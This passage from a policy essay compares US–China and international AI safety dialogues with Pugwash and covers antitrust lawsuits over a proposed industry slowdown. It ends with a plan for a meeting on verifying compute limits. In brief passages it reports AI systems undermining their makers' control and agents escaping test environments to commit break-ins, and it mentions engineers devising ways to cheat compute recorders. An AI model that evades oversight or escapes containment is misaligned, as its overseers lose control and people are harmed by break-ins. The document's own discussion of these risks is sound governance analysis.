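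## How AI scientists' dialogues divide private talk from public statements

Pugwash held private discussions and made public statements through one organisation, whereas AI scientists have spread these tasks over several kinds of meeting. Many of the same people attend more than one kind. In one long-running series, scientists talk in private and sign a joint text before leaving. Other talks produce no joint text, and outsiders may hear of them only months later. Organisers of the largest appeals collect hundreds of signatures, mostly from people who never met to discuss the wording.

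### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The signed texts come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, or IDAIS, which began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Four computer scientists convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio and Yao have each won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Later meetings took place in Beijing in March 2024, Venice that September, Shanghai in July 2025 and London in 2026. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, runs the dialogues with local partners.

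The International Dialogues on AI Safety are about as large as the first Pugwash conference. They list 19 signatories for Ditchley, 24 for Beijing, 31 for Venice and 32 for Shanghai. Most are academics, but the head of research at ByteDance and the chief executive of Zhipu AI, both Chinese companies, signed in Beijing, and a researcher from the American company Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, has signed three of the texts. The lists give most signatories' employers, so a reader could mistake a ByteDance scientist's signature for the company's.

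In Beijing the participants spent the first day discussing AI risks, their research and possible regulation, and had agreed on a text by the end of the day. On the second day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads. Two dozen people working in two languages rarely agree so quickly, so somebody had probably prepared a draft. The AI scientists seem to have avoided the long drafting that Szilard disliked at Pugwash, but to have decided some of their conclusions before the discussion. In London they took longer, and Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes the participants drafting and signing their statement over three days.

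The organisers publish no rule on attribution, but they seem to name the people who signed and leave out who said what. In their press release on the Beijing meeting, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), they quote Bengio's praise for the meeting and name Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI, among the executives who heard the proposals. They also report that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the text but don't name them, so a reader can't tell how senior the officials were or whether they were only being polite.

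Participants who disagree can only decline to sign, as Szilard did in 1957. The organisers name Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, among the prominent attendees in Shanghai, but he is not on their list of signatories. He may have objected to a sentence in the statement, or his laboratory's role as a host may have made signing awkward. The organisers give no reasons for missing signatures and publish nothing like Feld's account of the 1981 Geneva workshop.

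### What the signatories asked for

The first statement, which Stuart Russell's research centre, CHAI, published in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, was already quite specific. The signatories asked governments to require registration of AI models above a certain level of capability, and independent audits of the companies that build the most advanced ones. They also wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. Anyone with access to a company's accounts could check that last request, but most of what came later could not be checked in this way.

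In Beijing the scientists turned to "red lines", things that no AI system should ever do. They wanted to prohibit systems that

- copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval,
- seek power,
- deceive the people who build them,
- help anyone make weapons of mass destruction, or
- carry out serious cyberattacks on their own.

It is harder to say when a developer has crossed one of the lines than to see what the signatories feared. For example, human approval is a weak test of whether self-improvement has crossed the line if a company's managers approve everything. This became a practical problem within about two years. Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, reports that more than 1,300 AI developers and executives warned in July 2026 that they "could be close to automating AI research".

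The Venice participants worked on how to enforce the red lines. According to the summary in AGORA's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), they asked states to prepare for emergencies, adopt a "Safety Assurance Framework" and support independent research on verification. Under the framework, developers would have to show their own government that a system would not cross the red lines. An international body could later set standards for these national checks. The text in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* adds that countries could make access to their markets depend on compliance.

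This was the closest the dialogues had come to describing a treaty, but Futurism, a technology news site, found the signatories much clearer about remedies than about the risks and how they might arise. The criticism is reasonable for a reader who saw only the Venice text, but the Beijing red lines had addressed some of what it left out six months earlier. Outsiders have difficulty following a series of short statements that build on one another.

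Perhaps with this criticism in mind, the Shanghai signatories began with evidence, describing examples of existing AI systems undermining their makers' attempts to control them. They then asked governments to require safety tests before and after a system's release, and to agree on red lines that outsiders could verify, with an international body to coordinate the work. They also called for research into systems that are safe by design.

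In London the scientists narrowed the subject to the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons. They predicted that within a year, people with minimal technical skill and no government backing would gain some of a state's cyberattack abilities. They asked governments to treat this as a common threat, protect critical infrastructure, strengthen safeguards on advanced models and get better at testing them. The forecast is the most useful part because anyone will be able to judge by the middle of 2027 whether it was right. It is also a technical finding that scientists from both countries signed, like the 1957 Pugwash findings on fallout.

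The spending target came first and the enforcement scheme in the middle. The latest text describes a danger most precisely, but its proposed remedies are fairly general, so the requests did not simply become more specific over time. General remedies may be sensible, because governments on both sides are more likely to accept a warning about criminals with powerful software than an international body that inspects their companies.

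### Geneva, 2023

While the founders of IDAIS were preparing their first meeting, some of the same companies were holding talks that the public did not know about. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. The *Financial Times* revealed the meetings in January 2024, citing several people who knew about them. Most of the public information still comes from that report, which other outlets repeated.

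According to The Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*, the talks were organised by the Shaikh Group, a mediation organisation that specialises in regions of conflict. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions. DailyAI adds that ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu were absent, and that Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not take part. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tech and geopolitics* reports that governments knew about the talks. Participants said the meetings had let both sides discuss the risks of AI and encourage investment in safety research.

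The Western participants worked for companies building advanced models, but the Chinese companies doing the same work sent nobody. If an OpenAI researcher described a safety test, the Chinese experts could discuss it but could not promise that Baidu would try it, or say much about what Baidu already did. The Chinese state was better represented than Chinese industry, which had also been true of science at Pugwash.

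Secrecy probably helped the companies attend, since they were competing with Chinese firms and depended on Washington's goodwill. But they lost control of how the public heard about the talks. Firstpost (2024) called the diplomacy "clandestine", which suggests wrongdoing, although the governments had been told and the subject was safety. Pugwash usually avoided such headlines by announcing its meetings. The sources of the leak may have wanted the talks made public, since what they told the newspaper was favourable. The participants issued no joint text, so their accounts cannot be checked against a shared record.

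### Seven years of quiet talks

The longest-running track-two dialogue on AI between the two countries is less secretive. The Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have brought together experts on AI and national security since October 2019. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). The teams met quietly in neutral countries, with funding from two private foundations, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024). During the pandemic they met online.

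The participants sign no joint appeal, but each side has released its own reports, and the two teams compiled a glossary of AI terms, published in August 2024. According to Brookings (2025), the participants had found early on that they lacked common definitions, and so could not be sure what the other side's answers meant. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua researcher who took part, told China Daily that the point was to understand "why we define things differently" as well as to agree on definitions.

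A glossary has some advantages over a declaration. Officials can use it whatever policy they prefer, which makes producing one a form of honest brokering, and participants don't have to hide disagreements to finish it. A definition is also less likely than a demand to embarrass a participant at home. But few people outside the field will read a glossary, so it does little to inform the public.

David Edelman, an American participant and former government official, explains the purpose of the talks in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He argues that officials rarely have time for long discussions or detailed studies, so unofficial experts can look for places where the two countries' policies might overlap. Governments keep "total deniability" and can adopt or reject the ideas. He says such talks may supply better ideas, but does not claim that they give anyone better access than official diplomacy.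 His colleague Ryan Hass, another former official, adds that progress has been "very jagged" and that some meetings seemed to achieve nothing.

The first official talks on AI between the two governments, in Geneva in May 2024, do not fit this argument well. Hass calls them "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda and the outcome. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), another Washington research institute, agrees that they produced no meaningful progress. By then, the unofficial experts had been meeting for more than four years and knew a good deal about how the two countries' approaches to AI differed. Either they did not pass this knowledge on, or the officials who planned the talks did not use it.

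Other unofficial talks end with a joint text. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and a Chinese partner hold an off-the-record dialogue on the digital economy. After its eighth meeting, in October 2025, they published the *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) with a list of both delegations. Delegates can therefore speak freely about semiconductors for several days, but their names are published with the group's conclusions, as the names of participants in Pugwash workshops once were.

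### Appeals to the public

Many of the scientists who sign texts at closed meetings also sign public appeals. In September 2025, more than 200 scientists and politicians asked governments to agree on binding red lines for AI by the end of 2026. *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late* (Jackson, 2025) gives two examples of what these could cover, AI that launches nuclear weapons and AI that carries out mass surveillance. Governments are about to miss the deadline, and their failure will be easy to see because the appeal set a date.

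A larger appeal followed in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement on superintelligence, AI that surpasses human intelligence. Its signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it. Hum Urdu's *AI scientists, celebrities and global figures demand ban on superintelligence* (2025) reports more than 800 signatories in the first week. They included Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

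The organisers needed no conference for this because people signed a finished text, as the Nobel laureates had in 1982. The sentence was short enough for Bannon and the former Irish president Mary Robinson to agree on, but it left out the difficult parts, including who would decide that scientists had reached agreement and how one country would know that another was obeying the ban. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has adopted it.

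The mixture of names protected the appeal from the charge of being left-wing, which had hurt Pugwash, because an American politician could hardly say that of a text Bannon had signed. But the balance was between the American left and right, and it did nothing to make the appeal look neutral between the United States and China. In March 2026 a similar coalition, again including Bannon, announced a longer declaration on AI, with 34 principles ranging from human control to corporate accountability, according to AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). The Verge's *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026) traces the declaration to a private gathering. Once the allies wanted to agree on more than a sentence, they seem to have needed to meet, and to have preferred to do so in private.

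In October 2026, Hinton and Bengio joined 400 scientists who asked for a global body to oversee AI, after a series of cyberattacks exposed weaknesses in how companies test and contain their systems (*Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight*, The News International, 2026). Both men had signed a request for an international coordinating body at a closed meeting in Shanghai the year before, so a proposal from that meeting reached the newspapers under much the same names.

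### The Rome Declaration

Pugwash itself returned to public appeals in July 2026, as an organising partner of an assembly on AI and nuclear war at Castel Gandolfo, the papal estate near Rome. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) and an existing group of Nobel laureates initiated the assembly, and the Vatican hosted it. Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) gives the aims as examining the combined dangers and creating "public awareness and momentum" to reduce them, and does not mention a channel between governments.

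More than 200 people came, among them religious leaders, nuclear specialists, a member of the Russian Academy of Sciences, and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They met in private for two days and then signed a declaration in front of the press at Rome's city hall (Mares, *Nobel laureates call pope's encyclical a 'clarion call'*). Aleteia's *Nobel laureates call for end of AI-assisted nuclear arms race* (2026) counts 30 Nobel laureates and prize-winning organisations among those present, while Diaz-Maurin (2026), in *AI for peace*, mentions over a dozen laureates signing on the day. The difference doesn't necessarily mean that anyone refused to sign, because some of the 30 were organisations and others may have left early.

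The organisers had written at least part of the declaration beforehand. Clarke quotes a sentence from their preparatory materials about "an equally dangerous AI race" that also appears in the final text. They had also announced the signing before the talks ended. But some of the wording was still open until late. The copy on the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* website, Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), includes a request that nuclear states "strengthen strategic stability". The copy on the British Pugwash website, Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Rome Declaration* (2026), lacks those words, and so does the passage that Clarke quotes. The *Bulletin*'s copy therefore looks like an earlier draft. Specialists often use "strategic stability" for a condition in which deterrence works well, so people who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons had a reason to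 delete it. If they did, the deletion is the only public trace of a disagreement at the assembly.

The signatories covered a great deal of ground. They asked for

- a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into the systems that control nuclear weapons,
- a ban on fully automated self-improvement of AI unless people can monitor and stop it,
- legal liability for developers whose models depart from their published principles,
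- shared mechanisms that would allow a coordinated slowdown of advanced AI, and
- negotiations to eliminate nuclear weapons within an agreed time.

Much of the treaty proposal depends on the word "reckless", but the proposal does not define it. A year earlier, a smaller assembly of laureates in Chicago made more precise requests, asking nuclear states to give leaders more time to decide and to require at least two people for any decision to use nuclear force, according to Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025). A defence ministry could carry out either request without first deciding what counts as reckless.

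The heading of the Rome text describes it as "adopted by the participants", with no record of dissent. An AI company employee who attended is therefore among those who adopted a call to slow down his employer's work, whether or not he signed. By 1981 Pugwash left such statements to its governing body, but the Rome meeting, which Pugwash helped organise, returned to the older and riskier practice of issuing them in the participants' name.

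Afterwards, each group stressed the part it cared about. In Peace and Health Blog's *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons* (2026), IPPNW led with abolition, and the chair of its board argued that the weapons must be eliminated because AI's entry into nuclear systems "cannot be reversed". Mares reported a call for a treaty "banning artificial intelligence from nuclear launch systems", which goes further than the text. Like Epstein in 1981, the physicist David Gross, a Nobel laureate who signed, expected change to come from public pressure and not from government leaders.

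Specialists' published reactions were polite but cautious. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, a research group on security policy, called the declaration "a useful starting point" whose value would depend on whether governments turned its principles into rules. Governments had little reason to object to the first principle, because the American and Chinese presidents had already agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The organisers have since opened the declaration for anyone to sign, which may help a campaign but will not settle what the declaration means by "reckless".

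### The designs compared

| | International Dialogues on AI Safety | Closed US–China talks | Public appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in the room | Roughly 20 to 30 scientists, policy experts and company staff, who then meet officials | Geneva: Western company staff and Chinese experts. Brookings and Tsinghua: experts on AI and security, some of them former officials | Superintelligence: no meeting of signatories. Rome: more than 200 people from many fields |
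| Whether the meeting is announced | Yes, with the statement | Geneva: no; the press revealed it. Brookings and Tsinghua: the series is public, the sessions are quiet | Yes; in Rome, before the talks had ended |
| Attribution | Signatories named, remarks in discussion not | Remarks private; some participants later speak publicly about the talks | Signatories named; Rome's first two days private |
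| Who signs | Individuals, mostly with their employers listed | Geneva: nobody. Brookings and Tsinghua: each side publishes under its own name | Individuals; in Rome the participants also "adopted" the text as a body |
| How dissent is recorded | Only by a missing signature | Geneva: not in public. Brookings and Tsinghua: partly, in work on differing definitions | Only by a missing signature |
| Follow-up | Presentations to officials and another meeting | Further rounds, reports and ideas for governments | More signatures and new appeals |

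Only the Brookings and Tsinghua teams have a regular way to publish disagreements between the two sides, and they make the fewest demands. The people who make the most forceful public statements reveal the least about their disagreements.

### Pugwash as a precedent, and the effect on governments

Organisers of these dialogues often cite the Cold War as a precedent. The signatories in Beijing wrote that "international scientific and governmental coordination" helped to avert a nuclear catastrophe then. *Noema*, the magazine of the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the Venice dialogue, begins its article on the Venice text with the Russell–Einstein Manifesto and Pugwash, and compares the new dialogues with the old ones, which people credit with helping to bring about treaties. The Rome and Chicago declarations both end by quoting the Manifesto. The Beijing wording is the most defensible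 because it also credits governments. *Noema*'s comparison depends on the old dialogues having influenced those treaties, which historians have found hard to confirm.

Claims about the new dialogues' own influence also come mainly from the people who run them. In their press release on Venice, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, the organisers quote a claim that governments, including China's, had drawn on the earlier texts. Hi-Network's *Western and Chinese researchers identify red lines to prevent AI existential risks* took the presence of Chinese officials in Beijing as a sign of tacit government support. That is plausible, because the meeting could hardly have taken place there against the government's wishes. But a government can approve of a meeting for the prestige it brings and ignore the text. The Shanghai dialogue ended the day before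 China's main AI conference opened in the same city, and Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that Hinton also had private meetings around that time. He clearly had access. (Concordia's founder signed the Shanghai text, so he is not a detached witness.)

The presidents' 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons is weak evidence that the closed talks worked, because the principle was obvious and required neither side to give up anything it was known to want. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had, however, been discussing AI in national security for five years by then, and their members were close to both governments.

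The official US-China talks on AI are an unfinished case. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to resume them. In September, Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two governments had agreed to continue the talks and had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. The Venice signatories had publicly asked for incident reporting two years earlier, and Xiao Qian, who helps run the Tsinghua side of the track-two dialogue, had recently recommended better communication about major incidents. The idea could therefore have come from the public statement, the private talks, or the example of the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963.

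It is equally unclear where the subject of the official talks came from. Concordia AI reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted to stop powerful models from reaching "non-state actors", and the London signatories' text focused on the same danger. His proposal and their text appeared within weeks of each other, after AI models had begun finding security flaws that experts had missed for decades. Officials and scientists may simply have been alarmed by the same news.

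## How far the lessons of Pugwash apply to AI

People who call for an "AI Pugwash" want different things. Slaughter and Chehadé, in *AI's Pugwash Moment*, want scientists, philosophers, ethicists and humanitarians from every continent to agree on a framework for governing AI that can win local, national and global support. They take the first Pugwash conference as their model, but that was a small private meeting, mostly of physicists, and their plan is closer to what Cyrus Eaton wanted. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) also cites Pugwash as an example, and recommends venues for "open dialogue" between experts in many fields. "Open" could mean frank or public, and participants at Pugwash could speak frankly largely because the discussions were closed.

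Other writers doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons altogether. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports the objection that countries do not agree on the risks of AI, whereas the bombing of Hiroshima produced a unified response. This is a better argument against copying nuclear treaties than against copying Pugwash, whose participants met partly because they disagreed about fallout, inspections and missile defence. People who disagree about the risks have more to discuss, although they will find it harder to write a joint text.

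### Four ways to run a dialogue

The case for mostly closed meetings is that the people who know the most about advanced AI also have the most to lose by talking about it publicly. *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, comes close to recommending such meetings. It suggests that organisers use the Chatham House Rule, and says participants should understand the limits of one another's influence. Otherwise they may lose trust in a colleague whose employer does the opposite of what he recommended. Some Americans lost trust in their Soviet colleagues in this way when the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing after the 1960 Moscow conference.

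Supporters of a mostly public approach can use Epstein's argument that only public pressure moves governments. The argument may apply even better to AI than to the bomb, because AI companies have customers, staff and investors who can respond to a warning. The politicians and scientists who announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations in 2025 used this public approach. They sought agreement on the most extreme dangers first and left detailed rules for later. But a statement with modest demands is easy to ignore or mock, as the title of Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* suggests.

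Organisers can also hold a closed meeting and publish a text at the end, as the International Dialogues on AI Safety do. According to Pugwash, the Nobel laureates who met in Chicago in 2025 held panels off the record and then issued a public declaration. The text gives outsiders something to examine and participants a tangible result, but it usually doesn't show what the participants disagreed about.

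The remaining option is for separate bodies to do the brokering and the advocacy, as Russell came to prefer. Nuclear scientists have a little experience of this beyond Britain's disarmament campaign. The Amaldi Conferences cover much the same subjects as Pugwash, but their participants are delegates of national academies and scientific societies, and the organisers put less emphasis on public statements, according to *Political Problems Facing Governments in Using Scientific Advice* (2008). AI scientists already have something similar, though nobody planned it. Brookings and Tsinghua run quiet talks, while the Future of Life Institute collects signatures. This division protects the quiet talks only if officials don't see the same people doing both.

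### Experts who work for rivals

The physicists at Pugwash kept secrets for their governments, but they were not commercial rivals. Many leading AI researchers work for companies that compete for the same customers. Closed meetings help these researchers much less, because companies are secretive mainly to keep their methods from rivals, and the rivals are in the room. A researcher can safely describe how to test a model for dangerous abilities, but probably not how his company trained it. Negotiators of the chemical weapons treaty faced a similar problem over factory inspections.

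Competition law restricts company staff further. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains the American rules. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but when competitors agree to limit output, courts ordinarily condemn the agreement without hearing any justification. A joint pause in AI development looks very much like such an agreement. Safety may not justify a pause either. When an engineers' society argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, the Supreme Court called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

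Felstead applies this to a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. A developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities would pause work on it and notify the other developers, who would pause work on similar models until the danger had been dealt with. The legal risk is small if each developer decides for itself whether to pause. It is larger if each signs a contract with the same auditor, and largest if they sign a formal agreement with one another. But the provisions that would make a pause effective, such as notification, verification and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence that the developers made an agreement.

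Scientists who only discuss how to verify a pause have not agreed to one, but a cautious lawyer may still tell them not to take part. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside the companies about working together, and quotes Anthropic's request for guidance from regulators. A Lawfare article warns that even a perceived risk can deter companies from cooperating, and suggests that Congress could copy the existing exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks.

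The fear became more reasonable in September 2026. On the 12th, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay proposing that companies coordinate to slow AI development. He wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded favourably. Six days after the essay appeared, four subscribers to AI services sued the companies for agreeing to slow down.

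According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the subscribers allege an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and rely on no leaked emails, minutes or confidential witnesses. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew coordination was legally risky. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, adds that they cite a statement that senior employees of several companies signed in July. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* reports that more than 1,000 employees used that statement to ask the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research.

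Speaking in public therefore didn't protect the companies from the charge of collusion, and privacy would not have been a reliable protection either. The Chatham House Rule is only a promise between participants, and a court can order them to hand over their notes. Private talks between rivals also look worse if they come out later. What the companies discuss probably matters more than whether they do so in public. The plaintiffs object to rivals deciding together how fast to go, but not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress for rules.

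Many politicians share their suspicion. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep out competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs one of the two federal competition agencies, doubted the companies' sincerity. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse", although they want some kind of safety talks. The critics have a point, because the company in the lead has the most to gain if everyone slows down, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed this. Rotblat had no comparable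 commercial interest in a test ban.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) contains a debate, still unsettled in November, over whether existing law leaves enough room for competitors to cooperate on safety. Organisers of a dialogue can't wait for the answer, but they can make collusion less likely by letting a university run the meeting, inviting many people who work for no AI company, and ruling out discussion of prices or release dates.

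### The public's claim, and the speed of change

Karpf also asks who should decide the pace of AI development. Okoye made a similar complaint to Pugwash about whose dangers counted, but the question is harder to avoid with AI. Most people would notice a nuclear weapon only if somebody used it, whereas they encounter AI at work, at school and on their phones when it is working as intended. Experts meeting in private can reasonably work out how to measure a danger, but they have a much weaker claim to decide how much danger everyone else should accept or which benefits people should wait for.

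Private talks may also be too slow. Felstead cites the research group METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete on its own doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it grows eightfold between one annual conference and the next. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the American and Chinese governments went more than two years without official talks on AI. At the same rate, task length would grow 64-fold in two years. The American scientists' argument about missile defence still held when Moscow agreed to talks four years later, but advice about a particular AI model's abilities might be out of date before the participants got home.

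This is an argument against slow procedures more than against privacy. Khrushchev took up the 1962 proposal for sealed boxes within about three months, and an official can call an expert he already trusts on the day a question arises. Public appeals can be slow too, since governments have had more than a year to respond to the call for red lines. Urgent warnings about a new model need a faster route than a conference, but some questions, such as how to count the computer chips in a building, do not change with every new model.

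### When warnings become evidence

On 12 November 2026, four non-profit groups sued in San Francisco to stop the development of more advanced AI: the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that they asked a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. The groups rely on a Californian law against unfair business practices, and Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that they also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance.

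Much of the groups' case rests on things that AI systems have already done, including break-ins by agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environments in July. But the groups also use the companies' warnings to argue that the companies' leaders knew the danger and carried on. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and Elon Musk's talk of "civilization destruction". It also quotes Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, who said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that "there will be great companies created" in the meantime. Altman's remark sounds like a dark joke, but his opponents could still use it eleven years later. The groups do not accuse the companies of exaggerating, and write that "Unfortunately,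 Defendants are not wrong."

Companies will probably keep giving general warnings, because so many are already on record that one more adds little legal risk. They are more likely to withhold specific admissions, for example that a certain safeguard failed in a certain test. These admissions are the most useful to other developers and the easiest for a plaintiff's lawyer to use. A chief executive may still decide that speaking is worth the risk, but an employee invited to a dialogue has less to gain and must answer to a legal department.

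Silence would not keep the companies out of court, though. The opening pages of the complaint quote only fairly mild remarks by Meta's chief executive, about "many important concerns", and the groups sued Meta anyway. Florida had sued OpenAI in June for the opposite reason, accusing it of misrepresenting how safe ChatGPT was. Companies that sell shares to the public also have to disclose serious risks. The groups quote a disclosure filed two days earlier, in which Anthropic stated that a catastrophe involving AI might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover.

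So far the lawsuits haven't silenced Amodei. In November he published a sequel to his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), after subscribers had already used the first essay against his company. But he has unusually strong views and good lawyers, so his example is weak evidence of what his employees will risk.

The lawsuit may even make some warnings more believable. Listeners have good reason to doubt a warning that carries no risk for the speaker, especially if it also advertises how powerful his product is. A speaker who knows that a court may hold him to his words has a reason to choose them carefully. It also seems fair that people who hear they are in danger should be able to act on it, even though letting them do so makes speakers less candid.

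The plaintiffs in one lawsuit object that the companies agreed to slow down, and those in the other object that the companies have not stopped. A company could satisfy both groups by stopping on its own, but Felstead points out that this would mostly change which company is in the lead. He prefers a law that requires every developer to stop at a specified danger level, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Until Congress passes one, scientists can usefully work out how to check whether companies comply.

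### A dialogue about verifying a limit on training

Suppose a university in a neutral country invites 24 people from the United States and China to a four-day meeting. They would study how each country could check that nobody in the other had exceeded an agreed limit on the computation used to train one AI model. They would not discuss whether there should be a limit.

The question is technical enough to work on. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ operations, and a company has 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and spend 40 percent of their capacity on training. The company would reach the limit in

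10²⁶ / (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

Inspectors who came every three months could miss an entire training run. The participants might consider sealed recorders attached to the chips, much like the seismometers of 1962. They would have to ask whether a company could hide a run from the recorders by splitting it between buildings, and whether the records would reveal the company's methods.

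The organisers should announce the meeting and its agenda a month beforehand. Secrecy made the Geneva talks of 2023 look suspicious, and an American judge or journalist would be even warier of it today. Early notice does give opponents time to interfere. A government might refuse to let its scientists travel, or a company might withdraw its staff, and some useful meetings would probably never take place. But if an announcement would stop a meeting, a leak would cause it worse trouble.

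They should also publish who paid, how much and on what conditions, and refuse money from AI companies. Pugwash suffered for years from its association with Eaton, even though everyone knew about his money, and secret funding would have been far more damaging. Critics could use the information to attack the donor and ignore the findings, as the Senate staff did in 1961. Refusing company money would not make the meeting neutral, because a foundation that pays for talks on AI safety usually has opinions about the subject.

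The Carnegie Endowment says the 2024 official talks failed partly because the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Both sides should send people who understand chips and data centres. At most a third of the participants should work for AI companies, and none of those should be people who set prices or release dates.

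The organisers should publish everyone's name and employer when the meeting ends, although the strict Chatham House Rule would keep attendance secret. Outsiders can't judge whether rivals were colluding, or whether the group was competent, without knowing who was there. Publishing names is the hardest choice to defend because it exposes the people who are least safe. A Chinese engineer might face questions at home, and an American one might be named in a lawsuit. Those who can't accept the risk could send a written paper instead, but the group would then be unable to question them.

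The discussion should stay private. The group needs engineers who can think of ways to cheat the recorders, and they may not want to describe these methods in front of reporters or under their employers' names. But companies that wanted to divide up a market would ask for the same privacy, and the public could not tell the two kinds of meeting apart. An independent competition lawyer should therefore attend, stop any forbidden discussion, and publish a signed note on whether the participants kept to the agenda, though the public would still have to trust the lawyer.

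The group should publish its technical findings within about six weeks, in enough detail for other engineers to check them. Publishing quickly partly addresses the problem of speed and gives every company, invited or not, the same information. It could also teach cheats how to defeat the recorders. If the group finds a serious weakness, it should announce that the weakness exists but give the details only to both governments for a fixed period, perhaps six months. Officials might ask to extend the period, and if the group kept agreeing, it would end up doing secret work for them.

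Participants should not make joint policy requests. The meeting's report should set out several options, such as recorders, frequent inspections, a register of chips or no verification, with the cost of each and the size of the violation it would probably miss. A government that dislikes limits on AI could then use the report without endorsing a campaign. Epstein would have called this a waste of the participants' authority. If they came to believe that a disaster was close, he would have been right that a list of options was not enough, and they could sign an appeal organised by someone else. An unfriendly official would notice their names, but he couldn't claim that the appeal was the purpose of the meeting.

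The report should also describe the group's disagreements, for instance over whether a company could fool the recorders, because officials need to know how far to trust the recorders. Two rapporteurs with different views could write and sign this part, as Peierls and Schaerf suggested for Pugwash, and anyone could add a signed dissent. The Americans would probably add more dissents than the Chinese, which might make the Chinese look united when they were not. The rapporteurs could reduce this problem by not saying which country each argument came from, but a well-informed reader might still guess, because the published list would have only 24 people on it.
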